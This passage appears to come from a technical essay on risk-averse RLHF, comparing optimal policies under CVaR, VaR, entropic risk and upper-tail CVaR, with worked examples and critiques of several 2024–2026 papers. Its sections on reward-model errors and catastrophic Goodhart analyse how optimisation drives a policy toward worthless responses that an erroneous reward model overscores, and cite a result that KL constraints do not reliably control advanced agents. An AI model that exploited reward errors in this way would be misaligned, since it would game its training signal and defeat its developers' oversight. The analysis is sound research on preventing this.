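**Entropic risk.** This measure replaces the mean with −(1/λ) log E_π[exp(−λr)], where λ > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion. It tends to the mean as λ falls to 0 and to the lowest reward as λ grows. Like CVaR, it is not linear in the policy. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, handle such objectives by taking the derivative with respect to the policy's probabilities and using it as a reward. With M = E_π[exp(−λr)], the derivative here is −exp(−λr)/(λM), which gives

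π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( −exp(−λr(y)) / (λβM) ).

M is an average under the optimal policy itself, so the formula is a condition that the optimum satisfies and does not yet say how to find it. Their proof of convergence does not help, since it relies on a convexity property that they establish for best-of-N sampling and that entropic risk lacks. But the method used for CVaR works again. For every policy,

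−(1/λ) log E_π[exp(−λr)] = max over η of { η + 1/λ − E_π[exp(λ(η − r))]/λ },

as setting the derivative in η to zero confirms. For fixed η the optimum is the Gibbs policy for −exp(λ(η − r))/λ. Searching over η finds the best policy, and at that point exp(−λη) = M. The density ratio keeps rising with reward but levels off smoothly, and far below η it falls as the exponential of an exponential.

**Upper-tail CVaR.** A developer who cares only about the best share α of samples gets the mirror image. In the notation used here, the theorem of Wang and colleagues for this case gives

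π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) − t)₊ / (αβ) ),

where t minimizes t + β log E_ref[exp((r − t)₊/(αβ))]. All responses below t keep their reference proportions, and the reweighting happens above it. In the five-response example t is about 2.69, between two reward levels, which cannot happen for the lower tail.

The table gives the density ratios in that example, with α = 0.2, β = 1 and, for entropic risk, λ = 1.

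| Objective | Log density ratio, up to a constant | −4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | r/β | 0.004 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 1.76 | 4.79 | 0.43 |
| Lower-tail CVaR | −(η − r)₊/(αβ) | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.02 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 1.15 |
| VaR | one value below η, a higher one above | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.53 |
| Entropic risk | −exp(−λr)/(λβM) | <0.001 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 2.25 | 3.59 | 0.55 |
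| Upper-tail CVaR | (r − t)₊/(αβ) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 4.00 | 0.14 |

The rows of the table use different divergences, so they compare the shapes of the optimal policies and do not rank the objectives. Lower-tail CVaR is the only objective in the table that gives both a flat top and a steep drop at the bottom. VaR gives only the flat top, and entropic risk gives only the steep drop. CVaR is the lowest mean reward that any reweighting of the policy with density ratios up to 1/α can produce, and entropic risk replaces the cap on density ratios with a KL penalty.

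### Does the flat top protect against reward errors?

A reward model's most damaging errors are usually overestimates, because optimization favors responses with high scores. A policy that has the same density ratio for every response scoring above η should be less exposed to these errors than a Gibbs policy, whose density ratio grows exponentially with the score.

Suppose the reference also produces, with probability 0.001, a worthless response that the reward model mistakenly scores as 6. (The other five probabilities shrink slightly.) With α = 0.2 and β = 1, the threshold stays at 2. The CVaR optimum multiplies the faulty response's probability by 3.3, the same factor as for the good responses, and produces it 0.3 percent of the time. The Gibbs policy at β = 1 produces it 8.8 percent of the time, although the Gibbs policy stays much closer to the reference than the CVaR optimum does when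 there is no faulty response.

If the mistaken score is 10 instead, F(2) is still about 0.81, but F(10) is 10 + log 0.001 ≈ 3.09. The optimal threshold moves to 10, every genuine response scores at least 7 below it, and the CVaR optimum produces the worthless response practically every time. The Gibbs policy does so 84 percent of the time, which is slightly better but still very bad. The size of the overestimate makes no difference to the CVaR optimum until the mistaken score reaches about 7.7, when the policy switches to producing the worthless response almost every time.

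The cap of 1/Z(η) holds, but it depends on the threshold η, and a large enough error changes η. Even when η doesn't change, every response that scores above it gets the same full increase in probability, including bad ones.

Scores that are too low distort the CVaR optimum more than the Gibbs policy. Below the threshold, the log density ratio changes with the score at a rate of 1/(αβ), five times the Gibbs rate here. If the reward model scores a good response at 1 when it deserves 2, the CVaR optimum makes it 148 times rarer than it should be, compared with 2.7 times under the Gibbs policy.

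The cost bound is also a multiple of the reference policy's expected cost, and the reference may be less trustworthy than it looks. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study a base policy that is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. With such a reference, the bound is relative to the predictor's expected cost, not the trusted person's. They prove that a KL constraint to such a predictor does not reliably control a sufficiently advanced agent, and they report evidence from fine-tuning a language model that this result is plausibly relevant in practice.

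### Heavy-tailed rewards

The example with a score of 10 is a small case of a general failure. Responses at or above η have weight 1 in Z(η), so Z(η) is at least P_ref(r ≥ η) and

F(η) ≥ η + β log P_ref(r ≥ η).

If high rewards are not rare enough, the right-hand side grows without limit as η rises, so the objective has no maximum and there is no optimal policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, exp(tx) times the probability of exceeding x goes to infinity as x grows. Taking t = 1/β shows that any heavy-tailed reward makes the CVaR objective unbounded, at every α and β. For example, if β = 1 and the probability of a reward above v is v⁻³, the bound at v = 1,000 is already 1,000 − 3 log 1,000 ≈ 979.

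The failure does not require a heavy tail. If the tail is exponential, with P_ref(r ≥ v) = exp(−v/c), the bound is η(1 − β/c), which grows without limit in η whenever β < c.

The objective is bounded above if the reward has light enough tails under the reference policy. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that if the reward under the reference is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter σ², no policy can raise the mean reward by more than √(2σ² KL). CVaR never exceeds the mean, so the CVaR objective is at most E_ref[r] + √(2σ² KL) − β KL, which is at most E_ref[r] + σ²/(2β) for any KL.

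Wang and colleagues avoid the question by assuming bounded rewards. Mroueh objects to that assumption in general, because most reward models end in a linear layer that can output any number. With finitely many responses, the rewards are still bounded, and no tail is heavy in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. In that case F has a maximum, but it may lie at an absurd outlier.

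For the ordinary objective, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policies have arbitrarily high mean reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. They construct such policies by moving a probability of about c/t onto responses that score above t. This raises the mean by about c, while the added divergence vanishes as t grows. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model and the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy scores very high but is no more useful than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

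That construction fails against CVaR with α below 1, because a small share of spectacular scores leaves the worst share almost where it was. For a CVaR of v, a policy must put at least 1 − α of its probability on rewards of v or more. Putting that much there costs, by the divergence formula for VaR above, at least

(1 − α) log(1 / P_ref(r ≥ v)) − log 2.

In the v⁻³ example with α = 0.2, a CVaR of 1,000 requires a divergence of at least 15.9, and conditioning the reference on r ≥ 1,000 achieves it with a divergence of 20.7. The divergence can no longer vanish, but it grows only with the logarithm of the reward, so the reward eventually exceeds any penalty proportional to the divergence. A hard limit of KL ≤ Δ would keep the highest achievable CVaR finite for any tail, while the highest mean reward under a heavy tail would still be infinite.

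The small-α optimum conditions the reference on a score above a threshold t, and Kwa and colleagues study how the true utility of such a policy changes as t grows. They write the score as true utility V plus an error X and assume that the two are independent. If X is heavy-tailed and meets a slightly stronger condition on its shape, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the policy's average utility tends to that of the reference, because conditioning selects only for large errors. If X has a very light tail and V has no upper limit, the average utility instead grows without bound.

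The second result depends heavily on the error being independent of utility. In the paper's counterexample, utility V is standard normal, and the error is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so utility stays bounded as t rises. The paper gives the limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because the mediocre responses with V near 1 need the smallest error to score highly, but the limit is finite either way.

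Their measurements are mildly reassuring. They scored 16,000 sequences from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. However, the search could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores do not guarantee that errors are independent of quality. The models are also small and from 2023.

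Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe, but that clipping is harmful where large rewards are real, as for a stock-trading agent. Under the CVaR objective, clipping often does no harm. If we replace every reward above some level C by C, the shortfalls (η − r)₊ do not change for any η ≤ C, and the slope of the resulting F is negative for η above C. Clipping at C is therefore equivalent to requiring η ≤ C, and the optimal policy does not change if the optimal threshold was already below C.

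When a response is mistakenly scored 10, clipping rewards at 2 returns the threshold to 2 and the faulty response's probability to 0.3 percent. A developer using the Gibbs policy could also clip rewards, but clipping at 2 would remove the extra probability that the policy gives the genuine response scored 3.

Clipping can restore Taylor's guarantee. Let C be the highest reward that at least a share q of the reference's responses reach, with q fixed before training. Clipping rewards at C gives Z(η) ≥ P_ref(r ≥ C) ≥ q for every allowed threshold η, so no unknown cost can exceed 1/q times its value under the reference.

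## When the best threshold is not unique or jumps

The optimal policy is π_η for the η that maximizes the threshold objective F(η) = η + β log Z(η). If two thresholds tie for the maximum, two different policies are optimal, and a tiny change in β or α can switch the optimum from one to the other. The Gibbs policy, by contrast, is unique and changes smoothly with β.

### Why mixing policies lowers CVaR

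CVaR is convex in the policy, so choosing between two policies at random before each response can give a lower CVaR than the average of their separate CVaRs. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula applies one threshold to the whole mixture, whereas each policy alone can use its own best threshold. This is why the full objective can have several peaks.

Mixing policies does not provide the reduction in risk that investors usually get from combining assets. Acciaio and Svindland (2013) explain why in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?* Someone who holds half of each of two assets averages their returns, so a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. A mixture of policies is more like tossing a coin to decide which asset to hold, which gives no offset and adds the risk of the toss itself. Acciaio and Svindland prove that CVaR, measured as a risk, is concave on probability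 distributions, so it is convex when the sign is reversed to measure reward.

Other risk measures have a similar problem. Acciaio and Svindland consider convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and satisfy a mild continuity condition. Apart from the mean, every measure in this class assigns some mixture a higher risk than the average risk of its parts, so its reward version is not concave in the policy.

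If the risk measure is smooth, a strong enough KL penalty can make the full objective concave. Take entropic risk, −(1/λ) log M with M = E_π[exp(−λr)], and let R be the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Along a straight line between policies, the curvature of this term is at most Var_π(exp(−λr))/(λM²) times that of the KL divergence, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since Var_π(exp(−λr))/M² never exceeds sinh²(λR/2), the objective is concave whenever β ≥ sinh²(λR/2)/λ. For a pass/fail reward with λ = 1, any β above about 0.27 is enough. CVaR with discrete rewards has kinks, which a smooth penalty cannot remove at any β.

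Upper-tail CVaR does not cause this problem. It is a minimum over thresholds and is concave in the policy, so subtracting the KL penalty leaves a strictly concave objective with a single optimum. Takakura and colleagues prove more generally that an objective that weights each response by its rank in the policy's own reward distribution is concave if the weight rises with rank. The weight does rise when a developer samples N responses and keeps the best. Up to a constant, the objective equals −∫ W(C(v)) dv, where C(v) is the share of responses with reward v or less and W is an antiderivative of the weight. This is concave because C(v) is linear in the policy and W is convex when the weight rises.

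Lower-tail CVaR gives weight 1/α to the worst share α and zero to the rest. Its weight falls as rank rises, so W is concave and the same calculation yields a convex objective. Takakura and colleagues mention worst-of-N sampling, which keeps the worst of N responses, as a non-concave case that their convergence proof does not cover.

### A pass/fail reward

Suppose each response either passes, with reward 1, or fails, with reward 0. The reference policy fails 30 percent of the time, and α = 0.2. If a policy fails at least 20 percent of the time, the worst fifth of its responses are all failures, so its CVaR is 0. If its failure rate p is below 20 percent, its CVaR is 1 − p/0.2.

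The optimal threshold is always one of the reward levels, so only η = 0 and η = 1 can be optimal. At η = 0 no response falls short, so π_η is the reference policy and F(0) = 0. At η = 1,

F(1) = 1 + β log(0.7 + 0.3 exp(−5/β)),

and the policy's failure rate is 0.3 exp(−5/β) / (0.7 + 0.3 exp(−5/β)). F(1) falls steadily from 1 towards −0.5 as β grows, and it crosses zero at β ≈ 4.375. Above that value the reference policy itself is optimal. Just below it, the optimal failure rate is about 0.12.

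| β | Failure rate of the CVaR optimum | Its CVaR | Failure rate of the Gibbs policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.279 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.260 |
| 4.40 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.255 |
| 4.35 | 0.120 | 0.40 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.45 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.83 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.136 |

The jump occurs because reducing failures from 30 to 20 percent requires a divergence of about 0.026 but leaves the CVaR at 0. Only further reductions raise the CVaR, so the best policy either reduces failures well below 20 percent or stays at the reference.

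At the critical β, both policies score 0. The safer one has a CVaR of 0.40, offset by a penalty of 0.40. An equal mixture of the two fails 21 percent of the time, so its CVaR is still 0, but its penalty is 0.09. The mixture therefore scores −0.09, which is worse than either policy alone.

The same calculation works for any reference failure rate. If the reference's failure rate is at most α, F increases all the way from η = 0 to η = 1, so the optimal threshold is 1 at every β. If the failure rate is greater than α, the optimal threshold jumps at exactly one β.

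A jump can also occur as α changes, and a developer who lowers α to be more cautious may get a model that fails more often. With β = 4.375 and α = 0.25, the optimal policy fails 14.7 percent of the time. With α = 0.15, the optimal policy is the reference, which fails 30 percent of the time. At the smaller α, the CVaR improves only once the failure rate drops below 15 percent, and at this β the KL penalty outweighs any such improvement.

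When the reference policy fails more often than α, it is also a local optimum at every β, because any small step away from it adds a KL penalty and leaves the CVaR at 0. At β = 2, the reference scores 0, while the best policy fails 3.4 percent of the time and scores 0.36.

This matters for training methods that improve the policy in small steps. Takakura and colleagues list CVaR among the objectives their derivative-based method can handle. At the reference policy in this example, the derivative of CVaR is the same for passes and failures, so with exact derivatives the method would never leave the reference, however small β was. With a finite sample of responses, it could leave by chance, because the sample may contain fewer than 20 percent failures.

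Jumps also occur with more than two reward levels. In the five-response example with α = 0.2, the optimal threshold jumps from 2 to 1 as β rises past 1.20, and the probability of a response with reward 2 or more drops from 98 percent to 43 percent.

### The second derivative of F

Whether F has one peak or several depends on its second derivative. Suppose that rewards have a continuous density h under the reference policy, and write

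N(η) = ∫_{r<η} h(r) exp(−(η − r)/(αβ)) dr

for the part of Z(η) that comes from responses below η. The probability that π_η gives to those responses is q = N/Z, and the slope of F is 1 − q/α.

Raising η changes N in two ways. Responses with reward just at η start to count, which adds h(η), and the responses already below η lose weight at rate 1/(αβ). Therefore N′ = h(η) − N/(αβ) and Z′ = −N/(αβ). The quotient rule gives

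q′ = g − q(1 − q)/(αβ), where g = h(η)/Z(η)

is the density of reward under π_η at the threshold. Since F″ = −q′/α,

F″(η) = −(1/α) [ g − q(1 − q)/(αβ) ].

At a stationary point, q equals α, so the second term in the brackets becomes (1 − α)/β. The point is a strict local maximum if g > (1 − α)/β and a strict local minimum if g < (1 − α)/β. So a threshold can be optimal only if enough responses have rewards close to it.

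With finitely many reward levels, the density between levels is zero, so F″ there reduces to q(1 − q)/(α²β). This is positive whenever some but not all responses score below η, so a stationary point between two levels is a local minimum. In the pass/fail example at β = 4.375, the only stationary point between 0 and 1 is η ≈ 0.47. A fifth of π_η's probability lies below it, as the first-order condition requires, but F is about −0.11 there, its lowest value between the two levels.

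Because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, F never curves upwards faster than 1/(4α²β). Between two reward levels a distance d apart, F therefore dips at most d²/(32α²β) below the straight line joining its values at those levels. With α = 0.2, β = 1 and levels 0.01 apart, the dip is less than 0.0001. The dips are therefore very shallow for a fine-grained reward model, but there can be a deep one for a pass/fail grader.

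### A disagreement between two papers

The two papers that derive the threshold form disagree about whether F is concave. Wang and colleagues state in Theorem 5.1 of their February 2026 preprint that the lower-tail threshold objective is strictly concave. They conclude that any stationary point is the unique global optimum and that gradient methods find it reliably. Liang and Yu state in their Proposition 1 that their function G, which equals −F for pure CVaR, is nonconvex in general, so F would not be concave in general.

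Both papers have the correct first derivative but disagree on the second. Liang and Yu differentiate the parts of Z on either side of the threshold separately and keep the density term, which gives the formula for F″ above in their notation. Wang and colleagues first derive the second derivative for the upper tail and leave out the density term. They then carry the result over to the lower tail and obtain −q(1 − q)/(α²β) in the notation used here, which is the remaining term with the wrong sign. Leaving out the density term alone would have made F convex everywhere, the opposite of their claim.

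For the upper tail, the missing density term has the same sign as the remaining term, so their convexity result is correct. Their bound on the curvature fails for both tails because the missing term can be arbitrarily large. For the lower tail, they give a bound on all curvature, but Liang and Yu prove the same number only as a bound in one direction.

Liang and Yu's counterexample is any reward distribution with a gap, meaning a point of zero density with responses on both sides. In the gap, g = 0, so F″ is positive. The pass/fail reward has a gap, but it does not by itself contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem, because they assume a reward distribution without atoms.

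A smoothed version meets their assumptions. In this version, rewards are spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05 for failures and from 0.95 to 1.05 for passes, with α = 0.2 and β = 4. The reward is now bounded and has a density, and F has three stationary points.

| η | F(η) | g, to compare with (1 − α)/β = 0.2 | Kind of point | Failure rate under π_η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.019 | −0.016 | 3.0 | local maximum | 0.294 |
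| 0.432 | −0.102 | 0 | local minimum | 0.200 |
| 0.960 | 0.017 | 8.9 | global maximum | 0.114 |

Strict concavity would allow only one stationary point, so the theorem is false as stated. A search might naturally start at the reference policy's VaR, which is 0.017 here. Gradient ascent with small steps would then stop at 0.019, and the resulting policy would fail 29 percent of the time instead of 11 percent. F still has three stationary points if 5 percent of the reference's responses are spread evenly between the two clusters, so the problem does not require an empty gap.

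The reformulation in Wang and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 still holds, because its proof only swaps two maximizations and never uses concavity. Their bound on how far a small error in the threshold can move the final policy also holds, but it is of little use when the search stops at a peak 0.94 away from the right one. Their guarantee that any stationary point is a global optimum does not hold for the lower tail. Their proof that gradient search for the lower-tail threshold converges to the optimum also fails, because it assumes concavity.

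Their experiments do not settle the matter. Their two-dimensional example of the lower-tail optimum starts from a standard normal distribution and uses the sum of the coordinates as reward. That reward is also normal, and F is concave for a normal reward. Their image results directly measure the fine-tuned model's tail, so they hold whatever the shape of F, although a different threshold might have given a better tail.

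Liang and Yu credit Wang and colleagues with the reduction to a single threshold, but do not mention the disagreement about concavity in their discussion of related work. They cite Wang and colleagues' paper as published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, whereas the errors described here are in the preprint.

### When F is concave

If the density h of the reward under the reference policy is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is a concave function, then F is concave for every α and β, which rules out these difficulties. Normal, uniform, exponential and logistic densities are all log-concave, but a density with two separate peaks is not.

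To prove this, write

Z(η) = ∫ h(r) exp(−(η − r)₊/(αβ)) dr.

The shortfall (η − r)₊ is jointly convex in η and r, so the logarithm of the integrand is jointly concave. By the Prékopa–Leindler inequality, integrating the integrand over r gives a log-concave function of η, so log Z is concave in η, and so is F.

Liang and Yu's Proposition 2 uses the same argument but places its condition on the samples, requiring the model's output density to be log-concave and the cost to be a bounded convex function of the output. This is hard to apply to a language model, because its responses are strings of tokens, which have no natural notion of convexity. Applying the argument to the reward distribution instead avoids the problem, because a developer can sample responses from the reference, score them and look at a histogram of the scores.

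Since a language model's rewards are discrete, the condition can hold only approximately. If the reward levels are close together and their histogram is close to a log-concave curve, F is close to a concave function, with the shallow ripples described above. If the histogram has two clusters, F may have two pronounced peaks, but it need not, because log-concavity is sufficient but not necessary for a single peak.

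Log-concavity also prevents ties. If F were flat at its maximum over some interval, h would be proportional to exp(−r/β) there, and log-concavity would keep h at or below that exponential curve everywhere else. For the probability to be exactly 1 − α above the threshold and α below it, h would have to lie on the curve along the whole line, which is impossible because the total probability would be infinite. The optimal threshold is therefore unique whenever it exists, and it moves continuously as α and β change.

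A standard normal reward with α = 0.2 and β = 1 shows the well-behaved case. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the condition that a fifth of the probability lies below η becomes

exp(12.5 − 5η) Φ(η − 5) = 0.25 (1 − Φ(η)).

The solution is η ≈ 0.54. The top 30 percent of the reference's responses score above this threshold. The optimal policy gives them 80 percent of its probability, about 2.7 times as much as the reference does. The density at the threshold is about 0.93 under the optimal policy, above the 0.8 that the second-order condition requires.

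The CVaR rises from −1.40 under the reference to 0.33, with a KL divergence of 0.79. For comparison, the Gibbs policy at β = 1 shifts the normal distribution up by 1, which gives a CVaR of −0.40 with a KL divergence of 0.50.

Both policies have a mean reward of 1. For a standard normal variable, Stein's identity E[r w(r)] = E[w′(r)] holds for any well-behaved function w. Taking w(r) = exp(−(η − r)₊/(αβ)) and dividing by Z(η) gives a mean of P_π(r < η)/(αβ) under the optimal policy. At the optimal threshold that probability is α, so the mean is 1/β, the same as for the Gibbs policy. So when the reward is normal, the CVaR optimum at any given β has a better tail than the Gibbs policy and the same mean, but a larger KL divergence.

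With α still at 0.2, the optimal threshold falls from about 1.70 at β = 0.5 to 0.54 at β = 1, −0.11 at β = 2 and −0.46 at β = 4. As β grows further, the threshold approaches the reference's VaR of −0.84 without a jump.

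## When the penalty is placed inside the tail average

RLHF software usually subtracts the KL penalty from each sampled response's reward and trains on the regularized reward

G(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

A developer with such software can add risk aversion by maximizing the CVaR of G, which puts the penalty inside the tail average. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) state this objective in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* and also attribute it to Chaudhary and colleagues. If the policy is unrestricted, the solution is the Gibbs policy at every α, so the risk aversion does not change the optimum.

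### The optimum does not depend on α

Under the Gibbs policy, the log density ratio is r(y)/β − log Z_G. Substituting this into the definition of G gives G(y) = β log Z_G for every response, because the penalty rises by exactly as much as the reward. The CVaR of a constant is that constant at every tail level, so the Gibbs policy scores β log Z_G for every α.

No policy can score more. The mean of the worst share α never exceeds the overall mean, so

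CVaR_α(G) ≤ E_π[G] = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z_G − β KL(π‖π_G) ≤ β log Z_G.

The last inequality is strict unless π = π_G. For a single prompt, the Gibbs policy is therefore the only optimum.

Rewriting the reward in terms of the Gibbs policy shows what the tail of G contains:

G(y) = β log Z_G − β log(π(y)/π_G(y)).

A response has a low G if the policy produces it more often than the Gibbs policy does, whatever its reward. CVaR_α(G) equals β log Z_G minus β times the average of log(π/π_G) over the fraction α of responses where this log ratio is largest. At α = 1 that average is the KL divergence from the Gibbs policy, and as α approaches zero it becomes the largest log ratio of any response. Changing α changes how the objective measures distance from the Gibbs policy, but the Gibbs policy remains optimal.

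Unlike the objective with the penalty outside, this one has no local maxima besides the global one. For α < 1, any policy other than π_G can be improved by moving a little probability from the responses with the highest π/π_G to those with the lowest. This improves G for the first group and worsens it for the second, but the improvement affects CVaR more because the tail contains at most part of the second group. At α = 1 the objective is strictly concave, so it has only one local maximum.

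The five-response example with α = 0.2 and β = 1 shows how far apart the two objectives are.

| Policy | G at −4 | G at 0 | G at 1 | G at 2 | G at 3 | Mean of G | CVaR of G | CVaR of r, minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.85 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Gibbs | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.27 |
| Optimum with penalty outside | 24.81 | 8.81 | 4.81 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

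In the last row, the disastrous response has by far the highest G. The policy produces it about three trillion times less often than the reference does, so the penalty becomes a bonus of 28.8. The worst fifth by G consists entirely of the response with reward 2, which the policy produces 83 percent of the time.

A developer who puts the penalty inside the tail average therefore gets the risk-neutral policy. About 32 percent of that policy's responses have reward below 2, compared with 0.9 percent when the penalty is outside and β is the same.

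### When one tail covers all prompts

Some algorithms take the worst share α of all responses to all prompts. Write V(x) for β log Z_G on prompt x. Under the Gibbs policy, every response to x has G = V(x), so the pooled CVaR is the average of V over the worst share α of prompts. (If a prompt lies on the boundary, only a fraction of its responses counts.)

The Gibbs policy is still optimal. Under any other policy, the average of G over all responses to those same prompts is at most the average of V, by the single-prompt argument. These responses make up a share α of the total, so the mean of G over the worst share α is no higher than their average. The other policy's pooled CVaR is therefore no higher than the Gibbs policy's.

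However, the optimum is no longer unique. Let v be the highest V(x) among the prompts in the tail. An optimal policy must match the Gibbs policy on those prompts. On an easier prompt, it only has to keep G at or above v, which means it produces no response more than exp((V(x) − v)/β) times as often as the Gibbs policy does. If every reference response to an easier prompt has reward at least v, leaving the model unchanged on that prompt is also optimal. With pooling, α therefore determines which prompts require any training.

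### What Chaudhary and colleagues trained

Chaudhary and colleagues call their algorithm risk-averse RLHF, or RA-RLHF. In each iteration on film reviews, it samples 128 prompts, generates one response to each and computes the returns with a fixed reward model. It then updates the model on only the lowest-return responses, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning method for RLHF. The log density ratio is used only in this update.

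By that description, the algorithm ranks responses by r. But the paper's checklist describes CVaR of the regularized reward, chosen so that risk covers both the task score and the quality of the language. The paper therefore does not establish that RA-RLHF ranks regularized returns, although its public code could show whether it does. Liu and colleagues are no clearer, since they write the RA-RLHF objective as the CVaR of G but say that the algorithm ranks responses by their rewards.

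If the algorithm selects the tail by r and then averages G over it, divergence above the tail is not penalized. In the five-response example, the Gibbs policy scores 1.43 on this hybrid objective. A policy that gives 80 percent of its probability to the best response and divides the rest among the others in Gibbs proportions scores 2.77.

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to continue film reviews from the IMDB dataset in a positive tone. They also trained it to continue Wikipedia comments (the Jigsaw dataset) and web text (RealToxicityPrompts) without toxicity. They repeated the film review experiment with GPT-J (6 billion parameters). The table gives the average score of the continuations for the worst prompts, with the standard deviation over three training runs where they report one.

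| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J (one run) | −1.51 | −1.11 |

RA-RLHF scores higher in every row, though the runs on film reviews vary a lot. The worst prompts are those whose own text scores badly, so these numbers are not CVaRs. A model could do well on these prompts on average and still occasionally give a terrible answer.

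RA-RLHF also raised the average over all prompts, which for GPT-J was 1.24, compared with 1.01 for ordinary RLHF. No policy has a higher average than the risk-neutral optimum at the same divergence, so either RA-RLHF moved further from the reference or ordinary RLHF had not finished training.

Changing α did change the trained model. On film reviews, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 and then to 0.2 raised the mean score from 1.57 to 1.74 and then to 1.76. Perplexity on a fixed set of positive reviews, which measures how poorly the model predicts them, rose from 46.3 to 47.5 and then to 48.6. Chaudhary and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between reward and fluency. Ordinary RLHF produces the same trade-off when β falls.

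### What Liu and colleagues trained

Liu and colleagues compute the CVaR of G for each prompt, then average it over prompts and a range of tail levels. Their model receives α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training. A small network converts α into weights on extra sets of attention parameters, and another network predicts the threshold for each prompt and α.

The paper proves a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the "optimal CVaR frontier", the best achievable value of the objective at each α. For an unrestricted policy, this frontier equals the average of β log Z_G over prompts at every α, so a model that ignored α could reach it. The bound is valid, but it does not establish that the model's behaviour should vary with α.

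Their main experiments use Pythia-70M on film reviews, RealToxicityPrompts and the safety task Safe-RLHF. They also report results for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the risk-conditioned model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. As a baseline, they trained separate RA-RLHF models, each at one level. The table shows the CVaR of the safety score on Safe-RLHF, where higher is safer. The standard deviations over five seeds are about 0.2.

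| Model | Tested at 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.3 | 7.01 | 8.72 | 8.90 | 9.12 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.5 | 5.75 | 7.49 | 8.87 | 9.10 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.7 | 5.47 | 6.85 | 8.78 | 9.16 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk-conditioned, α matched to the test | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

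The training level affects how well RA-RLHF performs. The model trained at 0.1 scores almost 3 points higher on the worst fifth of responses than the one trained at 0.9. On film reviews, the model trained at 0.1 scores higher at a test level of 0.2 (0.66 against 0.29) but lower at 0.8 (0.79 against 0.89). The standard deviations for film reviews are about 0.25, so the gap at 0.8 could be noise.

The last row of the table is much weaker evidence about the effect of α. Any fixed model's CVaR rises with the test level, so the scores would rise even if the α input had no effect. The RA-RLHF model trained at 0.1 cannot adjust to the test level, yet its scores are within 0.06 of the risk-conditioned model's in every column. On RealToxicityPrompts, the gaps are at most 0.003. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate check, where they vary the α input at a fixed test level and report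 smooth, mostly monotonic changes in the tail.

Small differences in the table also deserve little weight because some of its CVaRs are inconsistent with each other. A model's CVaRs at two levels determine the average score of the responses between those levels. For the model trained at 0.7, the responses between the 40th and 60th percentiles would average 12.6, and those between the 60th and 80th only 10.3. This is impossible for a single set of responses ranked from worst to best, so sampling noise or some difference between the evaluations must affect these numbers.

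All these tests use the task score r, not G. They show that α changes the tail of the reward, but not whether the models came close to maximizing the objective.

### Why α might still matter in practice

If the exact optimum does not depend on α, the observed effects must come from something the proof leaves out. Several factors could be responsible, and the published experiments do not distinguish between them.

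A real model has limited capacity, so it may be unable to represent the Gibbs policy for every prompt. In that case, the best it can do is the closest policy it can represent, and α determines how closeness is measured. Suppose, in the five-response example, that a small model cannot distinguish the disastrous response, with reward −4, from the good one, with reward 2, and must change both probabilities by the same factor. At α = 1, the best such policy treats them as one response with their average reward of 1. It produces the disastrous response 4.3 percent of the time and the good one 22 percent of the time. At α = 0.2, the best such policy produces the disastrous response only 0.05 percent of the time, but it produces the good one only 0.24 percent of the time. An unrestricted model would produce the disastrous response 0.02 percent of the time at any α.

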